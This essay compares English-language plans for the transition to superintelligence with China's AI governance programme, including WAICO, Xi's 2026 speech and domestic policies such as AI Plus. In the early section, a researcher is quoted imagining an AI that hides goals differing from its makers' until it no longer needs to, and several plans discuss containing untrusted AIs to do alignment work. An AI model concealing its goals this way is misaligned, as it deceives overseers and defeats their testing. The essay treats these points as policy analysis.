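# The scarcity of Chinese and other non-Anglophone plans for the transition to superintelligence

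## What a complete transition plan contains, and what the English-language plans assume

A transition plan for superintelligence is a published proposal for how the world should get from today's artificial intelligence to machines far more capable than people, and how it should live with them afterwards. Research groups and campaigners in the United States and Britain have written most of the detailed plans. Chinese state bodies, laboratories and scholars have published a great deal about governing AI, as have authors and governments in Japan, Russia, continental Europe, India and Africa, but few of their texts cover both the whole transition and what follows it. How few depends on what counts as a complete plan.

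Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers who expect superintelligence soon usually expect AGI to come first and to speed up later progress, because systems that can do the work of AI researchers could build their own successors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says this feedback loop, usually called an intelligence explosion, could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

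Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. This is difficult because an automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a modern model's behaviour. As Scher and colleagues point out, no one can install a particular goal in those weights by hand. If alignment fails in a strong enough system, the result may be loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, described the central worry in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In his account, a system clever enough to notice that its goals differ from its makers' might hide the difference until it no longer needed to, and ordinary testing would find nothing wrong.

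### The seven elements

A complete transition plan covers the path from the present, through the arrival of superintelligence, to a stable situation afterwards. Most AI policy documents have a narrower scope. A safety standard or an investment programme can be excellent without specifying the long-term outcome.

A complete plan has seven elements. The examples below come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which has something on each. It is a year-by-year scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. The details come mostly from *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan's text but speaks only for himself.

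1. Expected timing: a plan has to state when it expects superintelligence, since a ten-year programme is no use against a three-year deadline. In Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and the plan delays it to 2040.
2. End state: it has to describe the situation it is trying to reach. Plan A gives aligned AIs the last word on a few catastrophic decisions, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while elected or party leaders go on running ordinary policy.
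3. Technical route to safety: it has to explain how anyone would make superintelligence safe, or find out whether it is. Plan A has developers stop in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, hold those systems inside guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment.
4. Who builds and decides: it has to name the bodies that develop the technology and those that authorise them. Existing companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models in Plan A, under a ceiling on capability that Washington and Beijing raise together.
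5. Ordered steps with triggers: it has to fix a sequence, and the event or finding that permits each move. Plan A's handover to the AIs waits until people are very certain that the systems are aligned, and the pause can continue indefinitely if they never are.
6. Verification and enforcement: it has to show how the parties would detect cheating and what they would do about it. American and Chinese auditors inspect each other's data centres in Plan A, and if the deal collapses, the centres built since it began are to be destroyed.
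7. Distribution of benefits: it has to settle who receives the new wealth, and when. Plan A pays Americans a "citizen's dividend" that begins in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year.

A plan can cover every element and still be unlikely to succeed. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does, according to Rodriguez and Cox. A plan can also cover an element too thinly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in great detail how to make computing power visible to both governments but says almost nothing about how they would negotiate which uses to permit. This is a fair criticism of how Plan A handles the fourth element. Two rivals who must raise a ceiling together need a rule for handling disagreements, and threatening to destroy each other's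 data centres is a poor substitute.

### Four plans from the United States and Britain

Plan A centres on an agreement over chips. Only a few companies design the processors that advanced AI needs and only a few factories make them, so the United States and China would take joint control of new supply. They would also trace existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. Alexander reports the team's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a party cheating with the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The plan therefore has to finish its work before then.

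Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes as a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned mainly with the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Their draft treaty would stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The halt might end once alignment research had succeeded consistently for years and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously.

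These two plans disagree most sharply about how long a deal can last. Alexander cites the New START treaty on nuclear arms, which Russia and the United States let expire in 2026 after its suspension in 2023, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. On that record, a fifty-year halt would probably break down without achieving anything. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is, that five years might not be enough, and that leaders can always shorten a long pause if the problem turns out to be easy. Both arguments seem sound, so safety may require a longer pause than any agreement can sustain.

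An earlier example is *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the staff of ControlAI, a British campaign group. It has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second creates an international system that can survive rivalry between states, and the third, headed "Flourishing", develops the science for powerful AI under human control. ControlAI has since turned to winning political support, and in *The Direct Institutional Plan* it asks citizens to press their lawmakers for national measures, which would then build pressure for a treaty.

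*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on threats, unlike the other plans, which rely on agreements. Under its central idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would sabotage the project, first covertly or by cyberattack and, as a last resort, with missiles. Because every state knows this, none would finish building it. The paper also proposes measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen national competitiveness. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such deterrence would prevent a race but doubts that it would stay stable. Once developers had hardened their projects against hacking and sabotage, only missiles would be left, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre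 could start a nuclear war.

Of the four, only Plan A covers all seven elements. The MIRI draft is more exact on verification and enforcement, but it ends at the conditions for starting again. *Superintelligence Strategy* is mostly about the standoff beforehand, and *A Narrow Path* treats its last phase mainly as a scientific programme. Complete plans are therefore rare in English too. Eli Tyre, in an endorsement collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), calls Plan A his best guess at a playbook mainly because there are so few serious contenders. The English list is thus a very short baseline for judging the results of a search for complete plans in Beijing or Delhi.

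This comparison counts a proposal as non-Anglophone if its authors or their institutions are based outside the English-speaking countries, whatever language they publish in. Sorting by language would misclassify many texts, because many Chinese, Japanese and European researchers write in English for international audiences, and governments issue official English versions of their policies. A Shanghai laboratory's English paper, for example, would count as Anglophone. Location is a better basis for the comparison because it is more closely tied to the government an author answers to, the funding and chips available, and the colleagues who criticize the work. It is still a rough guide, since researchers move and co-write across borders.

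### Six shared assumptions

Six premises recur across the English-language plans: (1) plans should center on superintelligence arriving within years; (2) the United States and its laboratories lead and act first; (3) limits on chips provide time or leverage; (4) the most capable models should remain under the control of a few actors; (5) safety means keeping control of, or aligning, a system more capable than people; and (6) distribution can be settled after the transition. No premise takes the same form in all four plans, and the plans contradict each other on some of them.

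Plan A depends most heavily on superintelligence arriving soon. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have taken over AI research entirely by the end of 2028, and the scenario's crisis, election and treaty all follow from a timetable like that. Hendrycks and his co-authors also organise their strategy around states that are trying to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think it could come soon but say that the date is hard to predict, and they argue instead that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. *A Narrow Path* also plans around the danger, though it schedules two decades without superintelligence. None of these arguments applies for a reader who does not expect superintelligence at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found Plan A so implausible that he did not know where to begin. Mowshowitz himself expects superintelligence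 soon, but he concedes that anyone who does not should oppose Plan A and everything like it.

American leadership is a story device in Plan A. In Alexander's account, the United States makes only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interests. An American president proposes the deal, and China accepts partly because an enforced tie suits the side that is behind. Kokotajlo has since gone further, arguing that Washington should regulate its own companies first and then invite Beijing to match it, because Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Both claims can be true only if Chinese laboratories would slow down after catching up because they had no one left to follow. That is a guess about Chinese research, and neither plan can settle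 it from the American side. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by having the two powers move together, with both on a founding Executive Council. ControlAI does not assume American leadership, since any country can legislate first and its own campaign began in Britain. Even so, the head of an American laboratory, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, set off the slowdown debate of September 2026 with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

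The plans come closest to agreeing on chips, but their proposals differ. Plan A and the MIRI draft would bind both superpowers equally. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for governments to track high-end chips to keep them from terrorists, and *A Narrow Path* starts from national law and new institutions. Even within this group, support for export controls, which restrict only one side, is not settled. Kokotajlo's list of useful steps for policymakers includes "enforcing or repealing" them.

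Controls on chips work only for a limited time because software keeps improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years (3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100), and a training run large enough to be banned under the treaty would become small enough to need no approval. They conclude that governments must also prohibit research that makes training more efficient. Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and asks laboratories to publish almost everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can check for unsafe practices and safety research can improve. It accepts that algorithms will spread as a result.

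The plans disagree just as deeply over who should hold the strongest models. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous AI from spreading, much as states do with fissile material. The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use but ban training stronger ones, and it deliberately limits the number of governments that can change the rules. *A Narrow Path* bars everyone from superintelligence for its first 20 years, so the question of who should hold it comes up only later. Kokotajlo, by contrast, told Rodriguez and Cox that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, and that other companies and countries should be allowed to catch up with the frontier. Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise lists spreading power across more companies and countries among Plan A's main proposals. Everyone in the world may use Plan A's models, but the models themselves stay in monitored data centres.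 This is much less open than an open-weights release, which publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it.

The common premise about safety covers two different ambitions. *A Narrow Path* calls for people to remain in control of what they create. Plan A relies on control only temporarily, to get useful research out of AIs that nobody fully trusts yet, and gives up some of that control in its final step. Scher and colleagues doubt the middle stage, because AIs weak enough to contain may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and AIs strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to use. Nate Soares of MIRI adds, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that people working on alignment with AIs would probably converge on wrong answers. He still sees value in the attempt, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. *Superintelligence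 Strategy* fits the premise least well, since MAIM restrains rival governments and would work the same way whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

Distribution gets the least attention of the six. The three pillars of *Superintelligence Strategy* are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before they lift the halt, and so before superintelligence, but they leave the solution to others. Plan A is the exception. Its dividend starts seven years before superintelligence and rises to $1.6 million per person by 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs.

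Plan A also caps each nation's economic growth at one doubling a year. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years and could crush its rival. Countries outside the central bargain would receive access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of future wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander says they would sort of, but not really, have a vote. He calls their inclusion a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because he thinks no other country can do much with AI.

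## China's international programme, from the 2023 Initiative to the World AI Cooperation Organization

Since 2023, Chinese officials have told foreign audiences that AI is an international public good, that much of the world may miss out on it, and that no single country should run it. They would not accept Alexander's view that countries outside an American-Chinese bargain matter little. In July 2026 they established the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, to promote their position.

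The nearest thing China has to an international plan for AI is a set of four official texts and a speech. The texts are the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a capacity-building plan from 2024, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and the WAICO agreement. President Xi Jinping gave the speech the day after the agreement was signed. Together, they contain far more about who should be able to use AI than about how to keep a very capable system safe. Neither the Action Plan nor the speech contains the words "AGI" or "superintelligence".

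### From the Initiative to the Action Plan

Chinese officials spoke about losing control of AI before China had an international programme on it. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people had to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. His remarks leave open who would press it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) collects this and similar statements. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has a reason to look for signs that Beijing would join one, but Zhang's concern about losing control is clear from his own words.

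Three months later the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the ministry supported UN discussions about an international AI governance institution that would deal with development, security and governance together. The ministry also encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks. This loosely resembles Plan A's idea of using AIs to work on alignment, but the passage describes no particular system or method.

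In 2024 the emphasis moved to capacity building, the diplomatic term for giving poorer countries the skills and equipment to use and regulate a technology. China promoted a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which passed by consensus, and published an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, lists both among China's main contributions. The shift widened the programme's audience, because almost any government can accept training and equipment, whereas safety rules for frontier models (the most capable of their time) apply to the few countries that build them.

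The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every July. The plan appeals to "all parties" in 13 points and is not binding.

Four of the points cover economic development. The ministry wants faster adoption of AI in manufacturing, health care, education, farming and poverty relief, with public services going first. It also calls for governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It names no country, but the phrase fits US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

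Three more points deal with infrastructure, data and resource use. One calls for clean power, networks, data centres and a unified standard for computing power, another for lawful and free flows of data, perhaps through a global sharing platform, and the third for limits on the energy and water that AI consumes. The Action Plan differs most from the English-language plans here, because it treats computing power as something that most countries lack, while Plan A and the MIRI draft treat it as something to count and restrict.

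The ministry devotes a separate point of the plan to open source. It proposes cross-border communities of developers, shared technical documentation, an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The word "non-sensitive" could prove important, because a government that decides a strong model is sensitive could withhold it without departing from the plan.

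Only one of the 13 points is mainly about safety. It is fairly practical, covering risk assessment, testing, tiered management, shared information about threats, emergency response, and research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). A stricter regime would also need these components. But the ministry does not define the tiers or require developers to stop, whatever the test results. Under capacity building, it also makes the useful suggestion of platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. If countries accepted each other's test results, that would be a small step towards verification, though they would still have to trust the tester.

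On standards, the ministry backs existing bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization. It wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governance and supports two new UN mechanisms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One of the two remaining points covers capacity building, and the other encourages companies and think tanks from different countries to talk to each other.

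Two phrases in the preamble, "respecting national sovereignty" and "ensuring safety and controllability", govern all of this. Sovereignty here means that each state chooses its own rules for AI and has its own access to the technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the Chinese term for controllability can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A government could therefore meet this requirement with a censored chatbot running on Chinese chips. The two principles would also conflict if one country's AI could threaten everyone. Other countries would want to inspect its data centres, but that country could refuse by citing a strong reading of sovereignty.

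### The WAICO agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the day the Action Plan appeared. Xi raised the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea on 1 November 2025, the first time it had been presented at a leaders' summit, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's proposal. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

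The most detailed account of the agreement is by Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. He writes that Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, building capacity, aligning strategies and technical standards, encouraging open source, and working with the UN process and other organisations.

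None of these functions involves inspecting a laboratory, counting chips, licensing a training run or penalising a member, and Magliveras's account of the other articles describes no such powers. He thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but it would have no evident way to check whether members complied. Its remit is also limited to civilian AI, so it would not cover a military project to build a very capable system.

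WAICO has two organs, a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chairperson with regard to a fair geographical spread, and it decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members the quorum would be 20, and a decision would need 14 votes if nobody abstained. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.)

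Magliveras worries more about the organisation's early days, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. A Council of three would have a quorum of two, and he warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, since one vote out of two is only half. He is right that a body with "World" in its name could begin as an arrangement between two or three governments. Xi announced on 17 July that WAICO had come into being, but in late August Magliveras still described its entry into force as a future event.

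WAICO's funding rules are unusually open. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, and the Council may also consider how rich a country is. WAICO can earn revenue from joint projects and accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's aims. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that aligns technical standards for its products, if the Council saw no conflict in that. A member that objects can leave with a year's notice.

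### Who signed and who stayed out

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters list of founding members: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, which makes 29 with China. The members include Kenya, South Africa, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are also among them, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a regional body for communications authorities.

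Eight more countries signed at the end of July. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, which would bring the total to 37.

The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* reports that no Western country signed. Magliveras expects some governments, such as the European Union, never to join because they already have binding rules. Others sent representatives to the conference but did not sign. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

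Membership is open to every state, so the list may grow. For now, China is the only known member whose laboratories are close to the frontier, and WAICO has no authority over the leading companies in the United States. Even if the Council had inspectors, it could send them to the Chinese laboratories but to hardly any others that matter for superintelligence.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the 2026 conference in person for the first time and said more about the dangers of AI than he had before in public. He asked how people should get along with thinking machines, and answered that AI should be a trusted tool and that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

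Xi's word "always" conflicts with Plan A's final handover of nuclear decisions to aligned AIs. The handover also conflicts with his November 2024 agreement with President Biden, noted by MIRI, that AI should not control nuclear weapons. *A Narrow Path*, in which people stay in charge throughout, is much closer to what Xi described. But he did not indicate how people would control a system that could outthink them.

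For the nearer future, Xi proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. An early-warning system could supply the triggers that a transition plan needs by alerting governments to changes, but Xi did not say which findings should lead to which actions.

Near the end, Xi called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese original is a little stronger than the official English. In it, Xi says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He does not ask developers to slow down. Likewise, he wants AI to be a fine steed that gallops with both "speed and stability", whereas Zhang Jun had feared a runaway horse in 2023.

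Specialists disagree about how much this means. In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati calls it Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, since an earlier warning in January was about future technologies in general. She also notes his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which may show concern about flaws in the models as well as misuse. But she finds no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment the way Western safety researchers do. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before had given human control a broader meaning that included preserving human judgement and power.

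Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, reads the speech as a real if modest change in the same forum. Leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks, she says, and Xi moved it forward. She connects this to the progress of Chinese models. Beijing could treat the safety of the underlying models as a remote problem when Chinese models lagged well behind, but no longer can. Her explanation is persuasive and suggests that official interest in loss of control will grow as the models improve. She adds that China still makes only modest demands on the developers of the underlying models, so the change so far is mostly in how much attention safety receives.

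In his passage on safety, Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. American chip controls are again the likely target. His objection applies to controls that one side imposes on the other, which some American strategists see as a source of leverage. It applies less to the arrangements in Plan A and the MIRI draft, which would bind both powers equally. Xi did not say whether he would accept limits of that kind.

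He also spoke of values, but in connection with culture, saying that AI should reflect humanity's common values and must not erode the diversity of civilisations. This concerns which traditions a model draws on when it answers people. A model could satisfy both requirements and still pursue goals that its makers never intended.

China's firm promises were all about access to AI. Over five years, it will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, MAZU, and set up application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training averages 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, which is useful but small compared with the shortage Xi described.

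Two action plans came out the same day. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments issued one on international cooperation. It covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open source, applications and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The other, on AI ethics, appeared under the guidance of the industry ministry. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists ethical oversight throughout a system's life, regulation proportionate to risk, clear responsibilities for developers and deployers, research on explainability and bias, and protection for children, older people and other vulnerable groups. Both plans extend the 2025 programme without changing its direction. The measures in these accounts apply to AI that countries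 already use or expect to use soon.

### Diplomacy and influence

Critics see the programme as a bid for influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that WAICO is a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese models and infrastructure. A government that trains its engineers on Chinese systems and adopts matching standards will find it expensive to switch later. The Decoder calls WAICO China's clearest attempt yet to build a parallel order outside Western influence. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would act on its statements about diversity when they conflicted with its politics. She finds it hard to imagine China supporting Taiwan's development of a language model based on the island's own government data and minority languages.

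Defenders reply that WAICO complements the UN. The agreement lists convergence with the UN process among the organisation's functions, and the 2023 Initiative had supported discussions within the UN about setting up an institution to govern AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. There is also a gap to fill, since Magliveras, who is critical of the UN's record, notes that its current AI discussions cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is preparing a treaty. Xue Lan, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, said on a panel in April 2026 that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

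However, fragmentation is an awkward argument for founding another organisation. Leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, had adopted a declaration that opposed duplication in AI governance and placed the UN at the centre. All four countries have now signed up to a separate body in Shanghai. The 2023 Initiative also placed discussions about a new institution within the UN, whereas Magliveras notes that China devised WAICO and has so far carried out the project by itself.

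China is probably both seeking influence and offering something useful, as large powers often do when they found institutions. Schaefer herself thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts, because many countries cannot afford the leading American models and dislike following rules that others wrote. The formal voting rules give Beijing no veto, at least in Magliveras's account. Better evidence of its intentions will be whether WAICO sends its standards to the international bodies that the Action Plan endorses, and whether members can buy from other suppliers without losing support.

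### Exclusion as a danger

The English-language plans mostly begin with what a superintelligence might do to everyone. China's international programme gives equal or greater weight to what may happen to countries that have too little AI. Xi warned of "new historical injustice" if the gap widens. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao et al. (2026) explain that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and influence over standards. Everyone else supplies data, buys the products and adopts the rules, and has little chance to move into more valuable work. They argue that short training courses and access to someone else's platform will not change this, because countries need local computing power, models in their own languages and their own means of testing for safety. By that measure, Xi's 5,000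 places are among the weaker parts of the programme.

Yao et al. call security risks a bottom line that the world must hold, and they want clear red lines. They also report, without much alarm, that governments have put less emphasis on security and more on development since 2025. They say Western governments have done the same, citing Britain and the United States, which renamed their AI safety institutes, and the summits in Paris and India, which turned towards innovation and investment.

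This order of priorities puts distribution early, whereas most of the English-language plans leave it until after the transition. It makes practical sense, because countries that expect nothing from AI have little reason to help police it. Plan A makes an offer to countries outside the central bargain for the same reason. WAICO goes further and gives its members a formal vote, although they would vote on standards and cooperation projects, not on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

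The two dangers also call for opposite policies on the strongest models. Open weights are the quickest way to close the gap in access, and Xi again encouraged open source in July. But once others have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it or shut down every copy. Schaefer observes in the DigiChina forum that the risks of open release grow with the power of the models, and Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of them. China has promised both human control and wider access. Continued release weakens human control, while restriction would again leave the countries WAICO is meant to serve waiting for access.

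## China's domestic plans: spreading AI through the economy and managing its risks

The Chinese government attaches dates, numbers and responsible agencies to its domestic AI policies, but mostly not to its international programme. Its priority is diffusion, which means spreading existing AI through the economy and public services rather than building more capable AI. Safety officials have also begun to plan for AI emergencies, including loss of control, but much of their work is advisory.

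### How a Chinese plan works

Every five years the Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations for the country's development, and the government turns them into a national plan, the 15th of which runs from 2026 to 2030. The last chapter of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a project on Chinese legal reform, explains how the plan should be carried out across the country. Provinces send their own plans to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which checks them against the national one. The provinces then guide the cities and counties below them. Ministries and provinces write detailed measures, and annual plans include the main targets.

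Eight of the 20 headline targets are binding, including those for forest cover and grain production capacity, and officials divide up responsibility for meeting them. The rest are "anticipatory", which means officials only have to create favourable conditions for meeting them. None of the 20 measures AI directly. The closest is an anticipatory target to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent.

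A company can ignore much of what the five-year plan says about AI, but it may lose money by doing so. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan's technology policies, Charles Sun of Yale writes that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for public contracts. Subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu AI, one of the leading model developers, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because large public contracts in effect required it. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute adds in the same forum that five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance that is flexible about methods. Outsiders can learn from them what Beijing wants to encourage, but much less about what it will do if AI develops unexpectedly.

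The government can also change the plan midway. It evaluates progress at mid-term, and if changes are needed, the State Council (China's cabinet) drafts them, the Party's Central Committee approves them, and the standing committee of the legislature makes the final decision. For this plan, mid-term should fall around 2028. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will take over AI research entirely by the end of that year, so if he is right, the review would come very late. Officials have a quicker route, since they must also report significant developments to the Central Committee promptly.

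### AI Plus

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, is the main text on diffusion. It was issued that August as "opinions", a type of document that instructs ministries and provinces but lets them adapt the measures to local conditions. The NDRC coordinates the work. AI Plus covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its measures range from crop breeding and factory design to tutoring, elder care, disaster warning and government paperwork.

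The State Council's targets are for adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Its target for 2035, which has no percentage, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of development as an intelligent economy and society.

These figures are imprecise. The smart devices include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), refers to the adoption of applications "such as" devices and agents, so other applications may count too. The State Council also did not define whether it meant 70 per cent of people, companies or devices. China might meet the 2030 target if nine in ten adults owned a phone with a built-in assistant, which could happen through ordinary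 phone upgrades. It might also meet the target if agents did most office work, which would transform the labour market.

Ministries and local governments have since turned AI Plus into narrower plans. CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, published by the research centre at Georgetown University, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) includes plans for research platforms and training bases for the energy industry, and CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* is a similar plan for schools and universities. Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan to 2030, repeats the national 90 per cent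 target and adds a local target of core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. If each province measures adoption in its own way, all of them could report success without anyone knowing how far AI had spread.

### General AI in the Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan largely repeats AI Plus, but it also calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". According to the newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026), this is the first use of "general AI" in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023.

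Specialists disagree about how to translate the phrase. Johanna Costigan argues in the DigiChina forum on the plan that the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI and refers to the range of a tool's uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. Triolo translates it as artificial general intelligence. AI Safety in China accepts either version but warns that the Chinese term may not have the same connotations as "AGI". Costigan also notes that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which she takes as a sign that officials see it as a longer-term goal. Her reading fits the plan's cautious wording, though one report's omission of the term is weak evidence. The wording still leaves room for companies with larger ambitions, such as DeepSeek, whose head, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said that he wants to create AGI.

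Chip shortages may partly explain the official preference for diffusion. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the same forum, thinks American export controls have pushed Beijing to get more from the hardware it has, through a national computing network and greater use of shared cloud services. She cites cloud utilisation rates of about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. If she is right, the preference could weaken as Chinese chips improve. The planners have also ordered feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which could train frontier models as well as serve hospitals and factories.

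Diffusion is therefore compatible with a race. Chinese planners write of winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics finds striking similarities between the Chinese plan and the American government's AI Action Plan, since both present AI as central to strategic competition and support open-source models despite the risks. He thinks the biggest difference is that the state has a much larger role in China.

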